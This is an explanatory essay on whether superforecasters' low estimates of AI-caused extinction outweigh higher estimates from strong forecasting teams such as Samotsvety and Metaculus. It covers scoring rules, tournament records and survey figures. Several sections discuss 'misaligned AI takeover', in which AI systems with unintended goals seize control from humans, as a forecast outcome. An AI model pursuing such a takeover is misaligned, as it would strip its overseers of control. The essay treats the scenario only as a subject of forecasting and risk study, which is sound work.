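# Skilled forecasters who give high probabilities of AI catastrophe

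## What is the argument from forecasting skill to low AI extinction risk?

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability of a future event by informed judgment, without a formal model, and later checking the estimate against what happened. Psychologists running large forecasting competitions since 2011 have found that some people do this better than others, year after year. The best known are the superforecasters, who earned the name on questions about elections, prices and wars. In 2022 a research group asked superforecasters how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 0.38%. AI specialists gave a median of 3%. The superforecasters' record seems to be a reason to believe the lower number. But other forecasters with strong records, including a small team called Samotsvety and the crowd on the website Metaculus, have given much higher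 probabilities of AI disasters, so the inference from skill to low risk is open to dispute.

### How a forecaster earns a record

A single probability forecast is almost impossible to refute. If someone gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the 70% estimate may still have been right. Forecasting skill can only be judged over many questions whose answers are now known. Each question needs a deadline and wording precise enough to prevent disputes about what counted.

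The usual measure of forecasting skill is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of holding until the end of the month, and Ben gives it 60%. If it holds, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it collapses, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions.

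If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

For very rare events, the Brier score separates good forecasters from bad ones only over a great many questions. Forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 can be scored only if it doesn't happen, since otherwise nobody would be alive to score them. In that case, a forecast of 0.38% would score about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% would score 0.0009, both nearly perfect. Survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

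The superforecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The Project scored thousands of volunteers and, after each season, gave the title to roughly the top 2%. They kept doing well in later seasons, which luck alone would not explain. But most of their questions had answers within two years. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the 2022 tournament, gives the examples of foreign elections, the price of gold and whether protests would break out in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

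### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock, Karger and colleagues at what is now the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. They had noticed that the most quoted estimates of threats to humanity came from one person, the philosopher Toby Ord, in a table in his book *The Precipice*, and they wanted figures from a large group answering identical questions. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed four subjects: AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war.

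The tournament had 169 participants. Accounts of the split conflict, but it was probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the reverse, but 89 superforecasters completed the survey that preceded the tournament, which would be impossible if only 80 took part. To find experts, the organisers wrote to universities, think tanks and companies and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and does not claim that it represents experts in general.

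Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain their reasons in writing. Everyone answered the central questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each person also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

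For the short-run questions, the organisers put money in escrow to pay bonuses for accuracy in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. This would not work for questions that settle in 2100, so for the long-run questions they asked each participant for their own belief and for guesses at what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the two guesses earned money, according to how close they came. This method is called reciprocal scoring. Tetlock and his co-authors had argued for it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) because ordinary tournaments are very poorly suited to a subject where feedback comes so slowly.

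Karger describes a trial of reciprocal scoring on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people who received no incentive. That is some evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But the tournament's headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, which they were not paid for, although discussions of the results sometimes treat these figures as if they had the same incentives as the guesses about others' answers.

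The medians for 2100 are below. The figures for AI compare superforecasters with AI experts. The figures for all causes together, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, compare superforecasters with experts from every field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
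| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

According to Karger, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.5% before anyone conferred, and AI experts put it at 6%. After months of argument, the gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups gave virtually the same probability, 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record supplies a rate, so the gap on AI was not due to a general habit of alarm among experts.

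The median also doesn't show how much superforecasters disagreed. The median superforecaster gave a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, but one had started the tournament at 21.9%.

It is also unclear how literally to take a number as small as 0.38%. When the organisers put the same question to the public, the median answer was 2%. They then showed people a list of rare events with known probabilities, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Some of the fall was probably an artefact, because several respondents in a follow-up picked the lowest number on offer. Karger's team had not tried the experiment on superforecasters by the time of the interview. The effect on them would presumably be weaker, because they have far more practice with probabilities.

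### Extinction, catastrophe and takeover

In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of all living humans within five years. Scott Alexander writes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades, so neither would clearly qualify. "Extinction" meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

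Much of the literature on AI uses two other terms. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humans, whether or not anyone dies.

These outcomes overlap but are not the same. If AI systems took permanent control and left eight billion people alive, that would be a takeover and an existential catastrophe, but the correct answer to both of the tournament's AI questions would be "no". If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, and the rest recovered, that would be a catastrophe but not extinction, a takeover or an existential catastrophe. A forecaster can therefore consistently give 0.38% to extinction and a much higher probability to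 takeover.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Superforecasters have proved accurate on questions that have settled.
2. Superforecasters give a low probability, 0.38%, to extinction from AI by 2100.
3. Accuracy on settled questions carries over to questions of this kind.
4. So the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is probably low.

The superforecasters' record and the figure they gave are factual, subject to the qualifications above. The argument depends on whether their accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts. The Institute says in its own summary that it is unclear how accurate the long-run forecasts will be, because nobody has tested superforecasters over such a span. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, whose writer normally believes forecasting crowds, makes the same complaint. It cites a literature review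 by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether short-range skill extends to long-range forecasts.

The claim still has some support. Karger says a reader might side with the superforecasters because they have a demonstrated record of calibration, which the experts lack. According to the announcement of the results, participants who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. The question is also not purely technical, because an AI system that wiped out humanity would have to win some kind of struggle against states and armies. One commenter on the tournament argued that superforecasters know more about such struggles than software specialists do.

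Karger allows, however, that a fast-moving technology may be exactly where general forecasting habits fail and frontier knowledge matters. Alexander noticed that superforecasters and experts used clear past data sensibly where it existed, as with natural pandemics, and came out fairly close to each other, but disagreed about things that had never happened. Forecasters who start from how often something has occurred have little to start from in the case of AI, yet the argument needs their skill to extend to that case. After the short-run questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk.

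Few people seem to defend the argument under their own names. It appears in comment threads, but mostly as an objection that writers worried about AI feel they must answer. Alexander is the clearest example. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and he wrote that the tournament had removed his usual grounds for disagreeing with experts, since the participants were good with probabilities and had no evident ulterior motive. He then lowered his estimate to 20–25%, still far from the argument's conclusion that the risk is low. Karger himself does not draw that conclusion. He warns against assuming that the truth lies anywhere in the range between the two groups' forecasts, and recommends checking whether a decision would change if one group's number replaced the other's. Sometimes the choice matters. According to Rodriguez, the economist Matt Clancy got very different results depending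 on which group's forecasts he used when he studied whether the returns to science are worth the dangers it creates.

Superforecasters gave AI extinction a low probability, but not a negligible one. Of the specific threats they forecast, they rated AI the most likely to cause extinction by 2100. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

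### What a counterexample needs

One way to challenge the argument is to find forecasters who are as skilled as the superforecasters but think the danger is high. If such people exist, the low estimate is the view of one group of skilled forecasters and not a result of skill itself. This would not show that the danger is high, but it would remove the reason that skill seemed to give for thinking it low.

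The forecasters must first be equally skilled, as shown by the same kind of evidence, which is their record on many resolved questions. Raw Brier scores can't establish this because they depend on how hard the questions were. Someone who forecasts only whether the sun will rise will score close to zero, which is a perfect score. A fair comparison measures each forecaster's scores against other people's on the same questions over the same period.

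They must also have answered a comparable question, with the same event, deadline and conditions. A probability of AI takeover, for example, should not be used as a probability of extinction. A forecast that assumes very advanced AI arrives by some date will normally be higher than one that leaves open whether it arrives at all.

Finally, the group must not have been selected for its views. If a team of excellent forecasters formed among people who already feared AI, their high estimates may reflect how the team came together and have little to do with skill. The same doubt arises if a group is mixed but only its worried members answer the question about AI. This condition applies to superforecasters too, since they chose whether to join the tournament.

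A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results pointed to two possible counterexamples. The commenter noted that Alexander had singled out Samotsvety and Metaculus as strong performers in his yearly forecasting contest, and that both gave higher probabilities of AI catastrophe or extinction than the average superforecaster. The commenter added that the sample was tiny and that community ties might explain the pattern.

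Samotsvety's forecasters earned their record in competitions with deadlines and scores, but they made their AI estimates outside a competition. The superforecasters' 0.38% did come from a tournament, but no accuracy bonus depended on that answer either, so the difference counts less against Samotsvety's estimates.

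## How good is the track record of Samotsvety and similar teams?

Samotsvety began in 2020, when Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland entered as a team on CSET-Foretell. A Georgetown University research centre had set up this public website to collect forecasts on technology and world politics for US policymakers. The site later became INFER, which a University of Maryland laboratory ran with its software supplier, Cultivate Labs.

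The founders then invited others. Lifland says they looked for people with very strong records and sensible comments, and found most of them on Good Judgment Open (GJ Open), the public site of the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, and a few on INFER and Metaculus. Some strong forecasters joined through personal contacts, which Lifland says tilted the team somewhat towards effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good in which AI risk is a leading concern. This matters when interpreting the team's AI estimates, but much less when interpreting its scores on elections or Covid.

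Samotsvety lists 16 members on its results page, including a former public health doctor, a philosopher and a data scientist. Eight have the superforecaster title. None of the three founders has it, but this is weak evidence against them because Good Judgment also considers comment quality and collegiality when awarding it.

### First place on INFER

Samotsvety's best-known results come from INFER's 2020 and 2021 seasons. The scores compare each team with the crowd, and a negative score means the team was more accurate.

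| Season | Samotsvety | Second-placed team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | – |
| 2021, as reported in September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | 0.064 |
| 2021, as reported later | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

The September 2022 row comes from an older version of the results page, Samotsvety (2022). The scores probably changed because questions from the 2021 season were still resolving. If so, the team's score improved by about 0.8 on the slower questions while the second-placed score got worse, which is weak evidence that the team's lead did not depend on the questions that resolved fastest.

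Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its homepage, wrote that the team had won "by an absolutely obscene margin" and was about twice as good as the next-best team. But teams' scores are running totals, so a team can have twice the score without being twice as skilled.

INFER ranks forecasters by "Net Brier Points", which, according to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), measure accuracy against the crowd. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, set out the formula behind this score, which Cultivate Labs also uses on GJ Open under another name. For a single question it is

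score = (1/*T*) × Σ (own Brier score on day *t* − median Brier score on day *t*),

where *T* is the number of days the question was open and the sum runs over the days on which the forecaster had a live forecast. A forecast stays live until the forecaster replaces it. The leaderboard then adds up the scores for all the questions. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) explains that a skipped question counts as 0.

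So a good forecaster's total improves with each extra question they answer and each day earlier they start. Schuler and his co-authors illustrate the effect of timing with two people who both give 75% to an event that happens. One forecasts on both days that the question is open, and the other only on the second. Their Brier scores are identical, but the early forecaster gets a total of −0.5 and the late one −0.25.

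The founders beat the median on GJ Open by 0.07 to 0.09 per question, which gives a rough idea of how much forecasting volume could matter. With an advantage of 0.08 and a forecast in place every day a question was open, a forecaster would need about 40 questions to reach −3.259. An equally good forecaster who covered 11 questions would finish at about −0.889. The whole 2021 margin could therefore have come from answering more questions and answering them sooner. In 2020 the winning score was nearly 15 times the runner-up's, so volume alone would explain that margin only if the runner-up had barely taken part.

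Samotsvety has not published how many questions it answered, so outsiders can't tell how much of its margin came from volume and how much from accuracy. Volume probably explains some of it, since Lifland had a reputation, at least on Metaculus, for forecasting on many questions. But answering more questions only helps forecasters who are already better than the median. A median forecaster's score will tend to stay near zero, and a worse forecaster's will tend to keep falling. The team also reports that it was still first in 2022, after it had cut back its participation.

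The number of members does not seem to have inflated the team's score. In 2020 the founders finished fifth, sixth and seventh as individuals, ahead of Molly Hickman, now also a member of Samotsvety, who came eighth with −0.529. If all these figures date from the same stage of scoring, the sum of the founders' scores would be −1.587 or better, so the team's −0.912 can't be a simple sum. It could be an average. Hickman's score was also far better than the second-placed team's, which suggests that the team competition in 2020 was weak.

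The crowd was also fairly easy to beat. INFER is open to anyone and expects participants to spend several minutes a week on the site, so a forecaster who takes the work seriously should beat the crowd's median. The 2021 result against the Pro Forecasters, whom INFER had selected, is stronger evidence of skill, although their score also depends on volume.

The team compiled this record itself, and the leaderboards it links to require an account. The rankings on the page are also inconsistent. The founders are listed as fifth to seventh in 2020, but Lifland's entry, updated in 2024, puts him first in both seasons. Questions settled later may have changed the rankings. There is no sign that the team invented anything, and it has published at least one detailed account of a failure. That post examined a 19% forecast for something that then happened, and the forecaster refused to blame the miss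 on bad luck. Still, the team could choose which tournaments to mention.

### Individual scores on GJ Open

GJ Open also shows each forecaster's average Brier score, which does not grow with the number of questions. The site lists the median user's average beside it, for the same questions and the days when the forecaster was active. It adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so scores range from 0 to 2, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Halving these figures makes them comparable with the Brier scores in the previous section.

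Twelve members have such scores on the team's page, most of them from May 2023.

| Member | Superforecaster | Brier score | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Mann | yes | 0.156 | 0.246 | 0.63 |
| Tolga Bilge | yes | 0.164 | 0.254 | 0.65 |
| Misha Yagudin | no | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.67 |
| Nuño Sempere | no | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.71 |
| Gregory Lewis | yes | 0.226 | 0.313 | 0.72 |
| Jared Leibowich | yes | 0.220 | 0.303 | 0.73 |
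| Sam Glover | yes | 0.228 | 0.309 | 0.74 |
| Vidur Kapur | yes | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 |
| Eli Lifland | no | 0.230 | 0.301 | 0.76 |
| Greg Justice | no | 0.191 | 0.251 | 0.76 |
| Juan Cambeiro | yes | 0.250 | 0.317 | 0.79 |
| @belikewater | yes | 0.208 | 0.253 | 0.82 |

All twelve beat the median, with errors 18% to 37% smaller. The eight superforecasters and the four other members have the same average ratio, 0.73, so the two groups did equally well on the only measure available for comparing them. The comparison is rough because the twelve chose their own questions and answered them at different times.

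The invited members' scores probably overstate their skill a little, because the founders recruited people who had done well, and people picked for good results have on average been somewhat lucky. Scores also depend on diligence. A forecaster who reads the polls every day and revises will beat an equally shrewd one who checks them once a month. According to the page, Glover's score got considerably worse after he became inactive in late 2021. GJ Open keeps old forecasts running and does not let users withdraw them, so his last answers presumably went stale.

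Members have also placed first or second in individual tournaments. Lifland came second in a 2021 contest that Metaculus ran with *The Economist*. Leibowich finished first of 7,000 in a GJ Open competition on the year's news. Cambeiro won a Covid-19 forecasting tournament held by IARPA, the intelligence research agency that funded the original Good Judgment Project. First places are less informative than average scores, because bold forecasters who get lucky are overrepresented among winners. The data scientist who won Alexander's 2022 forecasting contest said that he chose his answers to maximise his chance of coming first, and that he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded Ukraine.

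*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, and Samotsvety's forecasters meet that standard for short-range questions. Every question that counted towards the 2020 season must have resolved by 2023, and most of them probably resolved much sooner.

### Does the team beat superforecasters?

When Lifland published Samotsvety's AI forecasts in 2022, he gave them more weight than he would give an aggregate of superforecasters' answers. He admitted that he was biased, but said his experience made him fairly confident in this judgment. Readers asked him for evidence.

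He began with INFER, where he, Sempere and Yagudin held three of the top four places. At least a few superforecasters had taken part, and none had done better. He considered this his stronger evidence, but it has the same weakness as the team score, because the leaderboard rewards answering more questions and the superforecasters may have answered only a handful.

He then described two occasions on which he had disagreed with a superforecaster aggregate before the outcome was known. A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, the superforecasters put the chance of no invasion at 84%, and Lifland put it at 55%. Both leaned the wrong way, but he would score 0.30 on the 0-to-1 scale, much better than their 0.71. He acknowledged that the Metaculus crowd was close to his figure, so in this case the superforecasters did worse than a public website as well as worse than Samotsvety.

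The other disagreement was about the Delta wave of Covid in 2021. The superforecasters gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of new US cases would rise above 140,000, and a 2% chance that it would rise above 210,000. The median peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called this weak evidence, since cases never reached the higher threshold, but he thought 2% had been absurdly low.

One commenter, who had followed Covid closely, was not convinced. They looked up their own forecasts from the time and found that they had been 98% sure that cases would pass 100,000. The question had seemed extremely easy, so perhaps it was not typical of the superforecasters' work. Even an elite group will sometimes be clearly wrong, so a fair test would fix the list of questions beforehand instead of looking only at those cases.

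Lifland agreed that such a test would be better but said it would be hard to carry out because superforecasters keep most of their forecasts private. He also denied having searched for mistakes, saying he had looked at their public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days over several years and that it showed only about five forecasts at a time. He added that if the Covid question was easy, that made the superforecasters' error worse. The commenter conceded this, explaining that they happened to know the British figures in detail and that Britain was then one of the best guides to what Delta would do.

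The objection that Lifland picked his examples after the fact is only partly right, because he had committed himself before the outcomes and chose afterwards only which disagreements to report. The two examples still deserve little weight, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters who say 84% or 86% will be wrong about once in every six or seven such forecasts. Lifland had probably seen dozens of the superforecasters' forecasts by then, so a couple of misses of this size would be normal.

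A superforecaster who joined the discussion agreed with Lifland that superforecasters sometimes do not try as hard as they could, because nobody rewards them for studying each question in depth. This person ranked individual superforecasters somewhere between Metaculus and an ideal group, and said Samotsvety seemed close to that ideal. Samotsvety was less diverse than Metaculus and Good Judgment and lacked their more sophisticated methods for combining forecasts, but the superforecaster considered effort more important. If that is correct, the team's advantage comes from spending more time on each question, and superforecasters with the same time and incentives might match it.

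Lifland said he would be excited to see a tournament between Samotsvety, superforecasters and any other team that wanted to enter, but nobody seems to have held one.

### Alexander's contests

The nearest thing to a shared test is the forecasting contest on Alexander's blog. In the 2022 contest, 508 people answered 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year (Astral Codex Ten, *Who Predicted 2022*, 2023). The median superforecaster outscored 84% of the others. The average of the answers from the 12 superforecasters who took part beat 97% of the individual entries.

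Samotsvety appears in the 2023 edition. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that about 3,300 people answered 50 questions in January 2023, with at most five minutes for each. A smaller group then worked without a time limit and could see everyone else's answers.

| Entry in the 2023 contest | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Median of 56 superforecasters | 70th |
| Average of the 2022 winners who returned | 88th |
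| Manifold, a play-money prediction market | 89th |
| Average of all participants' answers | 95th |
| Samotsvety | 98th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |

Samotsvety, at the 98th percentile, did better than the average of the superforecasters' answers to the same questions, which fell between the 95th and 98th percentiles. Lifland's examples don't allow this comparison.

The result has several weaknesses. One member of the team did the work and showed it to the others, who raised no objections, so the result may reflect a single person's skill. For legal reasons the team could not enter the contest properly. It sent its answers in later, and Alexander took it on trust that they dated from January. He does not say whether the forecaster kept to five minutes per question. The pooled superforecasters had reached the 97th percentile the year before, and a gap of at most three percentile points over 50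 questions can come down to one or two surprising events.

Alexander also found that five of the top 15 entrants of 2022 entered again and averaged the 88th percentile. He concluded that most winners have skill at about the 90th percentile and owe the rest of their success to luck. A team with a single good result may also have been lucky, although luck is a less likely explanation for Samotsvety, which competed on INFER for more than one season. Alexander ranked Metaculus above superforecasters and, "probably, most of the time", above Samotsvety.

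Samotsvety's aggregate forecasts should be compared with those of a group of superforecasters, because averaging partly cancels out individual errors. In 2023 the median superforecaster reached only the 70th percentile, but the average of many superforecasters came far higher. Samotsvety's aggregate would therefore look impressive beside almost any single superforecaster. Against the superforecasters' aggregate, the team has one narrow and somewhat informal win. Together with the GJ Open scores, this makes it reasonable to treat Samotsvety as roughly equal to a group of superforecasters on short-range questions. A challenge to the argument from skill requires only that rough equality. Lifland's stronger claim may be true, but there is little evidence for it.

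### Newer results

Samotsvety's scored record has not grown much since. The latest update to a member's profile on its results page was in April 2024, and the team does not seem to have published results from later editions of Alexander's contest. The strongest recent result is from Peter Wildeford, who is not a member. He is a superforecaster and a leader of research organisations in the effective altruism movement, and he came first of 2,975 in a later edition, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. This was probably the 2025 contest, since 2,087 people entered in 2024, according to a participant's results in Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*.

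Wildeford's victory is better evidence of skill than most because he had done well before. He came 20th of 508 in 2022, and in 2023 he came 12th among those who could see the other entries. The commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement who suggested Samotsvety and Metaculus as possible counterexamples also named Wildeford, citing his strong record and above-average estimates of AI risk. But he is one person, and he moves in the same social circles as many of Samotsvety's members.

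Superforecasters have a more recent record on shared questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems and human forecasters. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives superforecasters the best Brier score, 0.086, compared with 0.103 for the two best AI systems at the time. These scores use the 0-to-1 scale and a different set of questions, so they cannot be compared with the GJ Open scores above. Samotsvety could settle much of the dispute by answering the same questions.

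### The Swift Centre and Sentinel

Two other groups resemble Samotsvety. Alexander called the Swift Centre "a lot like Samotsvety" and described it as a collection of top forecasters that effective altruists had brought together (reproduced on the wiki page *Samotsvety Forecasting*). Sentinel, which Sempere helped start, watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes and publishes forecasts about them.

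Neither Samotsvety nor the Swift Centre seems to have a team score from an open tournament, so the case for trusting them rests on their members' records, which are often good. Leibowich and Bilge forecast for both groups, as does a superforecaster who won a prize in Alexander's 2023 contest. Because of this overlap, the two groups are not separate evidence about how skilled forecasters think, and any agreement between them is partly due to the same people answering.

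All these groups do much of their work on questions that aren't scored on any leaderboard. During the war in Ukraine, for example, Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon there within a year. Alexander, who reported the figure, also pointed his readers to a comment that questioned the team's process. Russia did not use one in that year, but that outcome is only slightly more likely under a 1% forecast than under a 16% forecast, so it is weak evidence about whether the team's number was sensible.

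## What chance of AI catastrophe have Samotsvety's forecasters given?

Samotsvety has published two sets of estimates of AI disasters. In September 2022, eleven members gave a combined 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. In October 2024, a smaller group gave a combined 10% chance that AI would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The individual answers behind these figures ranged from 1% to above 90%.

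### The September 2022 survey

The survey grew out of Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on the ethics of the far future. Lifland mentioned in the review that Samotsvety had been discussing AI. He had expected his teammates to be very sceptical, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. In the comments, Wildeford asked for the team's numbers on AI takeover and on when advanced AI would arrive. Separately, the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, asked for forecasts on three questions. Lifland sent all five questions to the team, and Samotsvety published the results.

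Most of the eleven had read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, though those short of time had skimmed it or watched his presentation. The team had discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. About five members had some expertise in AI. Lifland's came from undergraduate research on making AI harder to fool and from a job at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning.

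Few people who forecast on public websites prepare this much. But the members all prepared with the same document, which argues for worry, so their answers are probably less independent than eleven separate forecasts would be. The team seems to have recognised the problem, as it mentioned in January 2023 that members had since thought about how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they come across.

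Each question began "What's your probability of" or "What's the probability of". The table gives the rest in the survey's own words.

| Question | Aggregate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI (TAI) by 2100, barring pre-TAI catastrophe | 81% | 45–99.5% |
| existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on AGI being developed by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |
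| AGI being developed in the next 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| AGI being developed by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |

"APS" is Carlsmith's abbreviation for AI that is advanced, makes plans and is strategically aware. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The FTX Foundation defined AGI, roughly, as AI that changes the world as much as cheap systems able to replace all human labour would.

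Under the condition "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", forecasters were to assume that no other disaster, such as a nuclear war, came before AI of this kind, but not that such AI would arrive. The 25% therefore allows for the possibility that nobody builds it by 2100, but it is a little higher than an unconditional estimate would be.

The other answers show roughly how much higher. One forecaster gave transformative AI a 99.5% chance by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, but nobody gave AGI more than 80% without that condition. Unless this forecaster saw a big difference between transformative AI and AGI, they thought there was about a one in five chance that a catastrophe would come first. For the whole group, the drop from 81% to 73% suggests a chance of about one in ten, which would lower the takeover figure from 25% to 22% or 23%. This correction is rough because the two definitions differ.

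The 38%, by contrast, assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and it covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including through human misuse. Lifland gave most of the weight to misaligned takeover but considered the other routes too likely to ignore, and he guessed that several teammates agreed. The overall probability requires multiplying the 38% by the chance of AGI by 2070. The survey did not include that chance, but it must lie between the 32% for the next 20 years and the 73% for 2100. The product is between 12% and 28%, before adding any risk from AGI that arrives after 2070. The two headline figures are therefore roughly consistent, but quoting 38% as the team's overall probability of doom leaves out the condition that AGI arrives by 2070.

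Four months later, the research organisation Epoch asked the team for new estimates of when AGI would arrive. Samotsvety (2023) reported eight forecasts, this time defining AGI as a system that could pass for a human in a demanding test with judges trying to unmask it. The average probability of AGI was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The team described these figures as somewhat higher than its 2022 ones and gave several reasons, including more time to think and more experience with the latest AI systems.

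The update included no new estimate of risk. Earlier arrival would raise the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if nothing else changed, but the members may also have changed their minds about the danger. Two of the eight put the chance that AGI would never arrive at 10–20%, because an unrecoverable catastrophe might happen first. One of them noted that this risk rises as people put more advanced AI to use, for example in nuclear command and control. The 25% would not include a nuclear war partly caused by AI in this way before APS-AI existed.

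### What the missing reasons cost

Lifland published no reasons with the 2022 forecasts because the forecasters didn't have time to write them. He referred readers to his book review for his own reasoning, which had led him to 35% for takeover by 2100 and 80% for transformative AI. He didn't explain the other ten forecasters' estimates.

The main drawback is that outsiders can't see where the members disagree. For a misaligned takeover to happen, someone has to build sufficiently powerful AI, it has to end up with goals its makers did not intend, and it has to win. The forecasters who gave 3% and 91.5% disagree about at least one of these steps. Answers for transformative AI ranged from 45% to 99.5%, so disagreement about whether such AI will arrive can account for a factor of only about two in the thirtyfold gap. Most of the gap must come from how likely they think the AI is to have the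 wrong goals or to win, and the survey had no questions about those.

The forecasts are also hard to update without knowing the reasons behind them. Someone who feared takeover because they expected AI companies to race each other should react to different news than someone who thought the technical problem was unsolvable. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, and a reader in 2026 can't tell which later events would have changed each member's forecast.

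In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026, two critics argue that a probability has no authority by itself. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and one of them advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a panel of AI experts. They say that someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to give reasons, because others can take the odds or leave them. But a government that acts on a forecast has to justify itself to the people it governs, and only the forecaster can explain the forecast.

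This is a good objection to basing a law on Samotsvety's 25%. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what skilled forecasters believe, since a good record can give some reason to trust an unexplained number. How much reason depends on the record's relevance, and the team pointed out that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were resolved within 12 months.

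### The 2024 estimates

In October 2024, seven Samotsvety members, four of whom had also answered in 2022, estimated the chance that each of several calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. The group put AI at 10%, behind war (23%), natural pandemics (22%), unexpected causes (21%) and a third world war (12%). Answers for AI ranged from 1% to 40%.

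The fall from 25% to 10% doesn't mean that the team had become less worried, because the later forecast looked ten years ahead instead of 78 and concerned a much milder event. A catastrophe in the tournament's sense would kill more than 800 million people, hundreds of times the 2024 threshold.

Some members added short comments, which are the closest thing to reasons that the team has published with its AI numbers. One wrote out a calculation. This forecaster gave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. If it arrived, the chance of a million deaths due to AI was 70%, and if it did not, 20%. That makes

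0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40,

which matches the highest answer in the list. The forecaster was assuming that wars fought with AI would count, along with misuse and takeover.

That assumption seems to account for much of this forecaster's estimate. Even with no chance of superintelligence, the formula gives 20%, ten or twenty times the lowest two answers. So the low forecasters can't have differed from this one only about how soon superintelligence would come. They must also have thought that ordinary AI was much less likely to cause a million deaths, or have counted fewer deaths as caused by AI. Samotsvety had said that an event could count under several headings, so an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. But one member was still unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged under AI, and another noted the overlap with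 the war category. Some of the gap between 1% and 40% probably comes from members interpreting the question differently.

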